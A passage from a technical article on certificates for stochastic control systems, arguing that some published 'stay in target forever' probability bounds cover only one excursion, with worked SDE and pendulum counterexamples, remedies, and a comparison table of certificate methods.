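Their experiments again used the linear plant and the pendulum, with a target that excluded small regions in two corners of the domain. Finding and checking the certificates took 3,660 seconds for the linear plant and 2,619 for the pendulum. Because the noise is bounded, the controllers may well keep the state away from those corners forever, but the certificates prove only that the state keeps returning to S.

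### What the "stay" probability covers

The same gap affects the second probability in the theorem of Neustroev and colleagues. Their proof applies the maximal inequality to the entire time after the trajectory enters the inner set, where V ≤ α_S. But condition 6 requires V to fall on average only outside this set. The bound 1 − α_S/β_S therefore covers only one excursion, from when the trajectory leaves the inner set until it returns.

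Take the running example with k = 1.5 and constant noise, dX = −0.5X dt + 0.1 dW. For V = x²,

GV = −x² + 0.01,

which is negative for |x| > 0.1. Choose the inner set |x| ≤ 0.12 and the target |x| ≤ 0.3. Condition 6 holds, and the formula gives a probability of 1 − 0.0144/0.09 = 84% for staying in the target for ever. The true probability is zero, because with constant noise the state eventually leaves every bounded interval.

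Neustroev and colleagues exclude this example by assuming that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium. Their pendulum test violates this assumption because its noise has constant strength. Wherever in the target the pendulum starts, this noise has at least a fixed positive probability of pushing the angular velocity out of the permitted range within a second. The pendulum therefore eventually leaves the target with probability one, so the certified 90% cannot be the probability that it stays there forever.

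The assumption would not be enough to repair the proof anyway, because V may still rise inside the inner set. Consider the earlier loop with three equilibria, in which trajectories move away from 0 and settle at 2 or −2, and add the noise 0.5X dW. This noise vanishes at 0. With V = x², an inner set |x| ≤ 2.4 and a target |x| ≤ 7.6, condition 6 holds and the formula gives 90%. But 0 is unstable, so the state never settles there. It keeps fluctuating and exceeds 7.6 infinitely often. (The loop has kinks that the theorem does not allow, but rounding them off would not change this.)

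### Conditions that prove permanence

One remedy is to require that V never rises on average anywhere, including inside the target. Ansaripour and colleagues describe a certificate of this kind, which Chakarov, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan published for random programs in 2016. V has to fall by ε on average outside the target and must not rise on average inside it. Summing the decreases then works without freezing V at the first visit:

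P(x₀ outside) + P(x₁ outside) + P(x₂ outside) + … ≤ V(x₀)/ε.

The left-hand side is the mean total number of steps that the trajectory spends outside the target. If this is finite, then with probability one the trajectory is outside at only finitely many steps, and after the last of them it stays in the target. V = |x| meets this stronger condition in the halving example, but V = x does not meet it in the random walk, because V can only rise from 0.

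Ansaripour and colleagues point out that the grid method cannot check such a certificate. The method requires V to decrease strictly at every grid state, but V has a minimum on a closed and bounded state space and cannot decrease from there.

With bounded noise, this problem can be avoided if the target contains a smaller set that trajectories cannot leave, whatever the disturbance. A ranking supermartingale for the smaller set then proves that trajectories reach it, and they stay because that set is invariant. The grid check is needed only outside the smaller set, and the target does not have to be invariant. For x⁺ = 0.5x + w with w between −0.1 and 0.1, the interval [−0.2, 0.2] can be the smaller set.

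In continuous time, the stay probability is correct if GV ≤ 0 inside the inner set as well, because the maximal inequality then covers all future time. The loop with the fluctuating actuator satisfies this with V = |x|^0.5 everywhere except at zero, which it never reaches. Once |x| falls to 0.001, the probability of staying within 0.1 forever is at least 1 − √0.01 = 90%. If the trajectory does leave, it returns to 0.001 with probability one and again has at least a 90% chance of staying forever. The probability of leaving N times is therefore at most 0.1ᴺ, so with probability one the trajectory eventually stays. Ansaripour and colleagues wanted to make this argument, and it works here because the 90% applies to all future time, not just to one excursion.

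| Certificate | Where V must fall on average | Reaching | Staying for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lechner and colleagues | outside the target | with probability one | only if the target is invariant |
| Ansaripour and colleagues | wherever V ≥ M | with probability one | not proved |
| Chakarov, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan | outside the target, with no rise inside | with probability one | eventually, with probability one |
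| Neustroev and colleagues | outside the inner set | with the certified probability, if trajectories stay in the domain | only if V also never rises on average in the inner set |
| Kong and colleagues, using boxes | outside the target and the unsafe set | with the certified probability | not claimed |
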